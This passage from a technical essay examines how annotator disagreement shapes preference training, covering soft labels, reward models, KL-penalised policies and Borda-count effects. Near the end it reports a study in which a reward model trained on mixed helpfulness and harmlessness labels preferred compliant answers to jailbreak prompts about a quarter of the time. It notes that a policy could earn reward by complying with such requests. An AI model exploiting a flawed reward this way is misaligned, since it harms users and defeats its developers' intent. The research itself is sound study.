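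A majority vote would also have chosen A, but the raw count shows that 40% of the annotators disagreed. Losing that warning may matter more to a developer building an answer key than the choice of A. A developer who discards every item with a probability below 95% would remove this item if the probability came from the vote share, but keep it if it came from the latent-truth model. Reinforcement learning would then treat the kept item like one on which all the annotators agreed.

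### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the data sets in which Zhang and colleagues had traced most disagreement to taste. Their stated central assumption is that each comparison has a latent true preference. They describe this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting votes, "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer." However, the model still counts a vote that differs from the inferred preference as an error and lowers its estimate of the annotator's reliability.

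The first of the method's two parts fits a confusion matrix for each annotator over three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It keeps the most probable label for each pair of responses and drops the pairs it labels as ties. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of giving the inferred label, averaged over the three labels.

The second part decides how much each remaining pair should count. It ignores votes for a tie, weights the other votes by reliability, and computes the share P for each side. The consistency of the pair is

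s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. Huang and colleagues convert s into a weight, ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how steeply the weight rises. They multiply the training loss for the pair by this weight.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or rollouts. Huang and colleagues also tried SimPO and IPO, two variants of DPO. They trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which are small by current standards.

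The weights differ less than the description suggests. If ten equally reliable annotators split 6–4, s is only 0.029. With λ = 1, the pair's weight is 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. The formula keeps every weight between 0.5 and 1, so even an evenly split pair has at least half the influence of a unanimous one. Using s itself as the weight would give the 6–4 pair almost no influence, but this version did no better than ordinary DPO on one main measure (a win rate of 35.54% against 35.55%). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller weights, which weakened training overall.

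The full method raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Ten of those 15 gains came with SimPO, which was unstable without the method. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's win rate on one benchmark from 31.6% before preference training to 12.3%. With the method, the win rate fell only to 25.6%, and the score adjusted for answer length rose above its starting point.

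An experiment with Llama on MultiPref separates the two parts:

| Training data and weights | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Inferred labels and consistency weights | 38.30% | 46.6% |

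Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. The two-answer example above has no ties, but here the share of pairs labelled as ties rose from 12% under the majority's labels to 29% under the inferred labels on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method identifies ambiguous pairs and removes them. That seems plausible, because a model with three hidden labels can label a pair as a tie when the votes point both ways, even if few annotators called it equal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out contested pairs rather than from finding the true preference in them.

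With the tie label, some contested pairs don't have to be given a winner, but the label can still count against people with firm opinions. An annotator's reliability score includes the probability that they vote for a tie when the inferred label is a tie. Someone who clearly prefers one response in such a pair gets a lower score, and so has less influence on other pairs. Huang and colleagues argue that the method doesn't unfairly penalise people who judged many ambiguous pairs. But it doesn't measure how difficult each pair is, and the tie label only partly makes up for that.

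The scores are also hard to interpret as facts about individual annotators. On MultiPref, annotators had an average reliability of 0.65, and Huang and colleagues traced the lowest scores mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator. They found systematic differences between positions, but a position may combine ratings from many people, so the HelpSteer2 scores can't show which individuals were careless.

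Both benchmarks use a language model to judge the trained model's answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. A higher win rate doesn't show whether the people whose votes lost weight would like the new answers, and Huang and colleagues did not ask those people.

### Telling a careless annotator from a dissenting one

Developers have good reason to look for careless annotators. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) quote a worker who had earned almost $2,000 on an annotation platform and complained that people there "tried to cheat and scam the system". But the usual filters can remove dissent along with spam. *Balancing Quality and Variation: Spam Filtering Distorts Data Label Distributions* (2025) notes that the measures researchers use to find spammers include similarity to other raters and agreement with them. Both would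 also flag the four annotators in the example.

Checking annotators against an expert doesn't solve the problem, because the expert has preferences too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share of items carefully and guesses on the rest. Guessing matches the expert half the time, so a careful annotator with the opposite taste, who matches less often, looks worse than someone who never read the responses. They estimate that, even under favourable assumptions, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 judgments per annotator on three of the four preference data sets they studied, because most pairs in those sets are close calls.

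They propose asking each annotator to judge some items twice. Under their model, the probability of giving the same answer both times is

½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ measures how often a careful annotator's answer is effectively a guess. With η = 1 and δ = 0.1, the annotator repeats the answer 95% of the time. Someone who always guesses repeats it 50% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on which answer the annotator prefers, so the six and the four would score equally well. With 20 repeated items, the careful annotator would match at least 16 earlier answers 99.7% of the time, and the guesser would do so only 0.6% of the time.

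But δ may be large on contested items. In the three-day experiment described earlier, people favoured the same response both times in 68% of comparisons. If those annotators were fully careful, δ was 0.64. A developer who assumed that δ was close to zero would conclude that the annotators had guessed on nearly two-thirds of the items. Repeats therefore work best on pairs where most people have a clear preference, whichever response they prefer. Repeats also fail to detect anyone who always clicks the first option, unless the developer swaps the order of the responses the second time.

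Another test uses *golden questions*, items with known answers that the developer mixes in with the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that these must have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. A question that divides people evenly is useless because a thoughtful annotator and a random one have the same chance of passing. In an experiment with 90 annotators, the researchers compared golden questions that met both requirements with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type, they split annotators into those who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining items when the checks were golden questions.

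Choosing golden questions can reintroduce the majority's taste. Liu, Cai and colleagues pick as candidates the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that human experts then review them. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may be certain about a pair that people who like short answers would judge the other way. A golden question can separate carelessness from dissent only if careful people of every relevant outlook would give the same answer.

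The pattern of disagreement between individuals provides further evidence. Two people who flip coins agree with each other about half the time on any set of items with two options. In the example, the four agree with one another on every contested item, yet the one-coin model gives them the same accuracy as coin-flippers because it compares each person only with the inferred answer. Agreement within a minority can also come from a shared misunderstanding or from copying, so it works better in combination with the other tests:

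| Annotator | Same item judged twice | Golden questions | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | Same answer about half the time | About half right | Agrees with anyone about half the time |
| Misunderstands the task | Mostly the same answer | Wrong where the misunderstanding matters | Agrees with others who share it |
| Has a different outlook | Mostly the same answer, unless the pair is a close call | Right | Agrees with others of that outlook |

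Misunderstanding and dissent remain the hardest to tell apart, because a golden question may not test the point an annotator misread. Written reasons, like those Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, can help. All of these checks require the developer to record who cast each vote, and the developer has to run the check on repeated items while the annotators are still available. If a data set contains only the winning label, or votes without annotator identities, the developer can no longer tell from it whether the four annotators were careless.

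## Training on soft labels that keep the votes

A developer who still has the votes can train on a *soft label*, which gives each answer its share of the votes, instead of a *hard label*, which keeps only one answer. The item with six votes for A and four for B would then have the label (0.6, 0.4) instead of A. In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels, this changes the prediction the model is trained to make.

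### Where the loss is lowest

Developers train most classifiers by minimising cross-entropy. If the label gives answer k a probability pₖ and the model gives it qₖ, the loss on one item is

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

If there are only two answers and q is the model's probability for A, the hard label A gives a loss of −ln q, and the soft label gives −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

| Model's probability for A | Loss with hard label A | Loss with soft label (0.6, 0.4) |
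|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 60%. With any number of answers, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the label, because cross-entropy equals the label's entropy plus the KL divergence between label and prediction. The model can't change the label's entropy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two match.

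The updates differ in the same way. A classifier computes a raw score z for A and converts it into the probability q. With the soft label, the slope of the loss with respect to z is q − 0.6, so updates stop changing the score when q reaches 0.6. With the hard label, the slope is q − 1, which stays negative however confident the model becomes, so every update raises the score.

*Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017) gives two examples of sentence pairs in which the first sentence is labelled as making the second true. In one pair, three people are inspecting a bicycle's front tyre in the first sentence, and a group of people is near a bike in the second. In the other, a laughing boy reaches for a balloon in the first sentence and plays with it in the second. When 1,000 people judged each pair, 86% agreed with the label on the first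 and 66% on the second, but training on hard labels pushes the model towards certainty on both.

### Early evidence from images and sentences

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to classify 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, and called the resulting data set CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of image classifier on the benchmark's single labels and again on the share of votes each category received.

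On other CIFAR-10 images, training on the vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On deliberately unfamiliar images, such as zebras that counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the correct labels fell by 29% on the first set and 38% on the second. Classifiers trained on the votes were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

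Part of the gain came from keeping each image's own votes rather than just softening the labels. After further training on single labels, one classifier, VGG, had a cross-entropy of 0.54 against held-out votes. This fell to 0.42 when every image received the average votes for its category, and to 0.34 when each image kept its own votes. But these photographs have right answers, and people disagreed mostly because a 32-by-32-pixel image is hard to make out, so the experiment is weaker evidence about differences of taste.

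Language offers more room for real differences of interpretation. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "the second sentence is definitely false" to "definitely true". If everyone perceived the same answer with some random error, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump. The researchers fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then tested both on ten ratings they had held back. About 20% of pairs had a substantial second hump, and the extra humps generally helped predict the held-back ratings. In one pair, people differed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. More context did not reduce the disagreement. People disagreed more about whole paragraphs than about single sentences, though longer texts also demand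 more attention.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 items for a data set called ChaosNLI. For 3,113 of these items, only three of the original five annotators had chosen the stored label. The new majority chose a different label for 25% of such items from one source and 32% from another. For example, one item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators had said it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this may or may not be true. Other items stayed divided, including one where people split 50–50 on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

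Vote shares from groups this large are repeatable. When a separate group of 100 annotators judged a sample of the items, their shares closely matched the first group's. The language models of the time, trained on single labels, matched the votes far less closely. On one part of the data, their probabilities were about as far from the votes as an equal split between all the answers would be.

Newer models may do better without special training. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in two annotation tasks. In all six comparisons, the probabilities were closer to the annotators' vote shares than the model's single most likely label was. A single label is at a disadvantage in this test because it assigns zero probability to every other category, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities were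 accurate.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave this research its usual name, *human label variation*, which covers plausible differences between annotators but not slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. She also found that most papers proposing ways to learn from the variation still scored their models against single labels, which can hide the benefit.

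### One vote at a time

A model can learn the vote shares without ever seeing a soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels with hard labels drawn from the same votes. At the start of each pass through the training data, their method draws one label per item according to its vote shares. The item in the running example would be labelled A in about 60% of passes and B in the rest. The average slope is then

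0.6 × (q − 1) + 0.4 × q = q − 0.6

which is the slope for the soft label. Individual updates vary more, but on average they push the model towards the same prediction.

The researchers trained a small image network on CIFAR-10H ten times with each kind of label. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy against the votes | Calibration error |
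|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.510 | 0.019 |
| One vote sampled per pass | 87.0% | 0.505 | 0.019 |
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.728 | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing (a hard label softened by a fixed amount) | 85.9% | 0.626 | 0.060 |

Soft and sampled labels gave statistically indistinguishable results. Majority labels lowered accuracy by only about one point but made the network's probabilities much worse, so a developer who checked only accuracy would barely notice the problem. The majority-trained network did retain some information about which images were contested. Its uncertainty correlated with the annotators' at 0.29, compared with 0.39 for soft labels.

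The two ways of using the votes led to different solutions. Training with sampled labels ended in a flatter "basin", meaning that the loss curved less sharply around the network's final weights (a maximum curvature of 105, against 242 for the other method). Researchers often associate flatter basins with better performance on new data, but here both methods had the same final scores.

A gap appeared when the researchers simulated having fewer votes. With five votes per image, cross-entropy was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for hard labels sampled from the votes. The sampled labels did better in all 12 comparisons across different numbers of votes and sampling methods. However, each setting had only five runs, and none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

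Sampling also worked only if the labels kept changing. Redrawing them every 50 passes instead of every pass raised cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to memorise each draw. Preference data with one vote per pair may have the same problem, because the sampled label never changes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested only one data set and one main network, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

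### How far off a few votes can be

Few data sets have 50 or 100 votes per item, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five. If a share p of all suitable annotators would choose A, the share who choose A in a random sample of n annotators has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 5, the standard error is √(0.24/5) ≈ 0.22.

| Votes | Standard error of A's share | Chance of a unanimous vote | Chance that B wins |
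|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 28% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.6% | 17%, plus 20% for a tie |
| 100 | 0.05 | almost zero | 2%, plus 1% for a tie |

Three votes can't produce a share of 0.6, and more than a quarter of the time they would be unanimous, making this contested item look uncontested. The ten votes in the running example also give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for A's share in the wider population runs from about 31% to 83%, so B might be the more popular answer.

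These errors matter less when a model can learn from many similar items, because the sampled shares are right on average, but majority labels are not. Across many such 60–40 items that a model can't memorise individually, majorities of three votes would choose A on 65% of the items, majorities of five on 68%, and majorities of 100 on about 98% (with ties broken at random). Collecting more votes per item therefore makes soft labels more accurate but majority labels more one-sided.

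Another way to get more information from a small group of annotators is to ask each one for probabilities. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of one answer and 49% sure of another, their votes will be unanimous. They asked 248 people to name the most likely category for an image, give its probability, and list any categories they could rule out. People could also name a second most likely category and give its probability. About six people judged each of 1,000 images.

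Networks trained on these answers had a cross-entropy of 1.37 against held-out CIFAR-10H votes, compared with 1.33 for networks trained on about 51 votes per image and 2.03 for those trained on hard labels. Answers from six people were nearly as useful as votes from 51, although each answer took considerably longer to give. The interface asked participants to consider how 100 other workers would respond, so their probabilities may combine their own doubts with a guess about other people.

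Averaging the probabilities also hides whether people are unsure or disagree. Ten people who are each 60% sure of A produce the same soft label as six who are certain of A and four who are certain of B. More information might resolve the first group's uncertainty, but it may not resolve the second group's disagreement if they want different things.

### Mistakes that stay in the label

The main objection to soft labels is that they also preserve mistakes. If A is the only right answer and four of ten annotators choose B because they misread the question, the label (0.6, 0.4) trains the model to give B a probability of 40%. Collecting more votes from people prone to the same mistake only makes the estimate of the error rate more precise. In this case a latent-truth model, or even a plain majority vote, would give a better label.

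*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the work on soft labels conflates error with plausible variation. It also describes a circular argument in which researchers take varied labels as evidence that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain why the labels vary.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey that also compared training methods on six data sets, shows the harm done by preserved errors. The table gives accuracy for three of the six, measured against "gold" labels, the reference answers supplied with each data set.

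| Data set | Gold labels | Majority labels | Soft labels | Gold and soft labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H images | 65.6% | 65.3% | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| LabelMe photographs of scenes | 97.2% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 96.8% |
| Parts of speech in Twitter posts | 89.1% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 90.1% |

Soft labels beat majority labels on all three datasets, but they beat gold labels only on CIFAR-10H, which has many votes from accurate annotators. On the other two, crowd votes were a poor substitute for gold labels. Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels work best when each item has many good judgments, and that otherwise combining gold and soft labels generally gives the highest accuracy.

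The gold labels are open to dispute too. The reference answer for one LabelMe photograph was "street", but every annotator chose "inside city", which Uma and colleagues consider acceptable. Some of the 12-point gap on LabelMe may therefore come from different labelling conventions. When the researchers scored models against the vote shares instead, models trained with the crowd's votes always did better than models trained on gold labels alone.

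Nie and colleagues used golden questions to block inattentive annotators. These questions can keep some careless errors out of the label, but not mistakes that careful people make on hard items. Lalor and colleagues write that matching the crowd may make a model worse if it already outperforms the average annotator. That risk is greater for today's models than for theirs.

Soft labels are the right target for a model that should predict how people will answer. They help a model answer factual questions correctly only to the extent that the votes reflect real uncertainty.

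### A loss is not a reward

All these results concern supervised losses. Cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities for all answers with the votes. Its penalty grows without limit as the probability of an answer that some people chose approaches zero, which stops the model from putting all its probability on one answer when the votes are split. A reward in reinforcement learning usually scores one sampled response and has no such penalty, so a policy that earns 0.6 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B gets the highest average reward by answering A every time.

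## How a divided vote becomes a one-sided reward and policy

A reward model can reflect how close a 6–4 vote was, but a policy trained on its scores usually gives the leading answer far more than 60% of the time. When the data contain a third response, the answer that six of ten annotators prefer can even lose.

### From votes to a reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ = r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap.

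Training looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If a share p of the votes went to A, the average loss on the pair is

L(Δ) = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ)

This is the soft-label cross-entropy again, so it is lowest where the prediction matches the vote share, σ(Δ) = p, which means

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 for a vote of six to four and ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 for a vote of nine to one. A reward model trained on every vote can therefore score a narrow win differently from a lopsided one.

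If developers keep only the majority's choice, a 6–4 item becomes the same training example as a unanimous one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems are trained this way. With p = 1, the loss, ln(1 + e^−Δ), keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) deals with such cases by adding a penalty on large scores. Short training runs also limit the gap, and so does having one network score many other responses. But none of these limits reflects the four votes for B, which are no longer in the training data.

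Data with a single vote per pair fall in between. If the network can't memorise individual pairs, opposite votes on similar pairs pull the gap back towards 0.41.

### From a reward gap to a policy

With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy π maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the reference policy and the sums run over all responses y. Adding a little probability to response y changes J at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise J. Solving for π gives

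π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two answers, the odds are

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × e^(Δ/β)

Dividing a modest reward gap by a small β produces a large difference in probability. The table shows how often the optimal policy answers A when the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

| β | Bradley–Terry reward (gap 0.41) | Vote share as the reward (gap 0.2) | Answer key with only A (gap 1) |
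|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For a 60–40 vote, the Bradley–Terry reward makes e^(Δ/β) equal to (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), so the policy reproduces the vote only when β is 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 vote makes the policy choose the leading answer 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

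The reference policy offers only limited protection. If it answers A 10% of the time, optimizing the Bradley–Terry reward with β = 0.1 still raises that share to 86.5%.

Without a penalty, A gets everything. If q is the probability of A, the expected reward is

q r(A) + (1 − q) r(B) = r(B) + qΔ

This is a straight line in q, so any positive gap makes q = 1 the best choice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses a 51–49 split as an example and calls the outcome preference collapse. Although sampled votes work well as supervised labels, rewarding the policy according to one randomly drawn vote wouldn't prevent this. A would earn 1 on 60% of draws and B on 40%, so A would still have the higher average reward.

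GRPO can also discard the size of the lead. Suppose a group contains one A with a reward of 0.6 and three Bs with rewards of 0.4. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. These are the same as for the rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the earlier example, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels Δ. If all the As in a group earn one reward and all the Bs another, a 51–49 vote pushes the policy as hard as a near-unanimous one. Real reward models also score different wordings of A differently, so the cancellation is only approximate, but shrinking the reward gap is still a poor safeguard when the algorithm rescales it.

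### Why a third response can reverse the result

Annotators with different tastes produce votes that depend on who was asked, while the reward model sees only the prompt and the response. The annotator's identity is then *hidden context*, a term that covers anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks responses by *Borda count*, after an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning a comparison:

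BC(y) = average over all responses y′ of P(annotator prefers y to y′)

Halpern and colleagues prove this by comparing average win rates, counting a response's comparison with itself as ½. At the lowest loss, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

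With two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. With three, it may not be, as shown by an example from the proofs of Siththaranjan and colleagues, applied here to ten annotators. The numbers measure how much each person values each response.

| Response | Six annotators | Three annotators | One annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
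| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A beats B by 6–4 and C by 6–4, while B beats C by 9–1. The Borda counts are

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33

B therefore gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A and A's average value is more than twice B's. An exact Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.15 above A. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equal probability, the trained policy would answer B 81% of the time and A 19%.

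The fitted scores also predict that only 46% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do. No single set of scores can match all three votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that such a misfit can arise even when every individual follows a Bradley–Terry model, because the mixture of individuals need not follow one.

Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority label before fitting the reward model changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that this gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first. Two developers with the same votes could train policies that favour different answers, depending only on whether they kept the minority votes. Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable, which can be a fair compromise, but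 critics object that it rewards blandness.

### What the votes leave out

The best-known example from Siththaranjan and colleagues concerns a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that eight users in ten have high incomes, and that the answers are worth the following (invented) amounts to them:

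| Answer | Eight high-income users | Two low-income users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 4 | 30 | 9.2 |
| Covers something else | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The vote is 8–2 against mentioning the grant, so the reward gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that mentions the grant half the time, the trained policy mentions it about once in a million answers. The reward rises, but the average value to users falls from 7.1 under the reference policy to 5.0. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses with a ratio called distortion, the best achievable average divided by the trained policy's average, which here is 9.2 / 5.0 = 1.84.

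The grant loses because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. A model trained to predict users' ratings with ordinary least-squares regression would learn the average ratings and score the grant higher. But a few people with extreme ratings could then decide the result for everyone, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

They also prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, then under mild conditions preference learning ranks responses by their average value. Random misjudgments therefore need not distort the ranking, but consistent differences in what groups value can.

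No way of fitting the votes solves this problem in general. Take two populations in which six people in ten prefer A. In the first, those six value A one point more than B, and the other four value B four points more than A, so B is better by one point on average. In the second, the six value A four points more and the four value B one point more, so A is better by two points on average. Both populations vote 6–4 for A, and asking more people doesn't change this. An algorithm that uses only the votes must give both populations the same ranking, so it will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general theorem with two populations that split evenly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the error in the estimated averages can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators who both follow the Bradley–Terry model.

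These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every population, but extra information can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one are enough to identify the types of voter. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### When honest votes don't pay

Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three responses, B wins because nine people prefer it to C. Suppose two of A's six supporters prefer B to C but vote for C to help A. B now beats C by only 7–3, its Borda count falls to 0.53, and their favourite, A, wins with 0.57.

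Strategic voting requires some knowledge of how others will vote, and the voter must happen to be shown the right pair. A paid annotator with no stake in the model has little reason to try. The incentive seems stronger where users' feedback trains the product they use, or where an organised group can submit many votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic reporting among the problems of Bradley–Terry-style reward learning, and notes that direct preference optimisation inherits the underlying problem of whose preferences count.

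### Reward models on contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on all the votes should give similar rewards to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B reward models on either the majority label or every annotator's vote. They evaluated the models on 500 held-out examples from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Even after training on every vote, the Bradley–Terry models separated the responses in contested pairs about as decisively as in pairs where annotators agreed. Keeping every vote did make the models less confident on agreed pairs, where the average probability they gave to the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref.

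A different kind of model, which predicts helpfulness scores directly, showed a similar weakness. After training on combined HelpSteer2 scores, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

The researchers then used a small reward gap as a sign that a pair was contested. They measured how well this worked with AUROC, the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a random uncontested pair, which would be 0.5 if the sign were no better than guessing.

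| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | – |

All of these are slightly worse than guessing, so contested pairs tended to get score gaps at least as large as other pairs. The same Bradley–Terry models matched individual annotators' choices about 65% to 68% of the time, so they had learned something about preferences. Models that predict a range of scores for each response were better at detecting contested pairs. The tested models are old and mostly small, and newer ones might do better, but larger size alone didn't help Nemotron.

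One likely reason is that a network can't score each response independently. If it learns from thousands of pairs that detailed answers usually win, it will also score the more detailed answer higher in a pair where people disagree about whether the detail is an improvement. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a reward model with limited flexibility ranks two responses in the wrong order even though every annotator agrees on which is better.

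Hidden context can also lead a reward model to favour harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic data set in which annotators had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer revealed which objective applied. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one that complied, to "jailbreak" prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

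| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Everyone who wrote the harmlessness instructions would presumably reject the harmful responses, but the mixed model scored those responses higher a quarter of the time. A policy trained against that model could earn reward by complying with some of the requests.

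### Duplicates and compromises

A Borda count averages over the responses in the data, so it depends on which responses are included. Suppose the developer adds two paraphrases of B to the example with A, B and C, and everyone values them exactly as they value B. A beats each version of B by 6–4, and the versions of B tie with one another. A's Borda count is now 0.58 and B's is 0.56, so A now has the top reward instead of B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

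Near-duplicates are common in preference data because developers often sample the responses from a language model, which tends to express the same few ideas in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry training isn't robust to these clones. They also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini wrote responses to the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance earned the highest average reward before the researchers added clones, and descriptions about art earned it afterward.

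Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its clone then share roughly the weight the response had alone. With these weights, the rewards in the Paris test hardly changed. However, the result depends on how the developer measures similarity, and a test on a single prompt with simulated annotators can't show how often clones alter rewards in practice.

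Bradley–Terry scores are also unreliable estimates of how often something is true or happens, even when the judge never errs. For example, a ball might roll left half the time, right half the time and never down the middle. A judge watches where it goes, then says which of two guesses was closer. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the ball goes right, and beats "right" whenever it goes left, so all three guesses win half their comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives each outcome a probability of one third, even though the ball never rolls down the middle.

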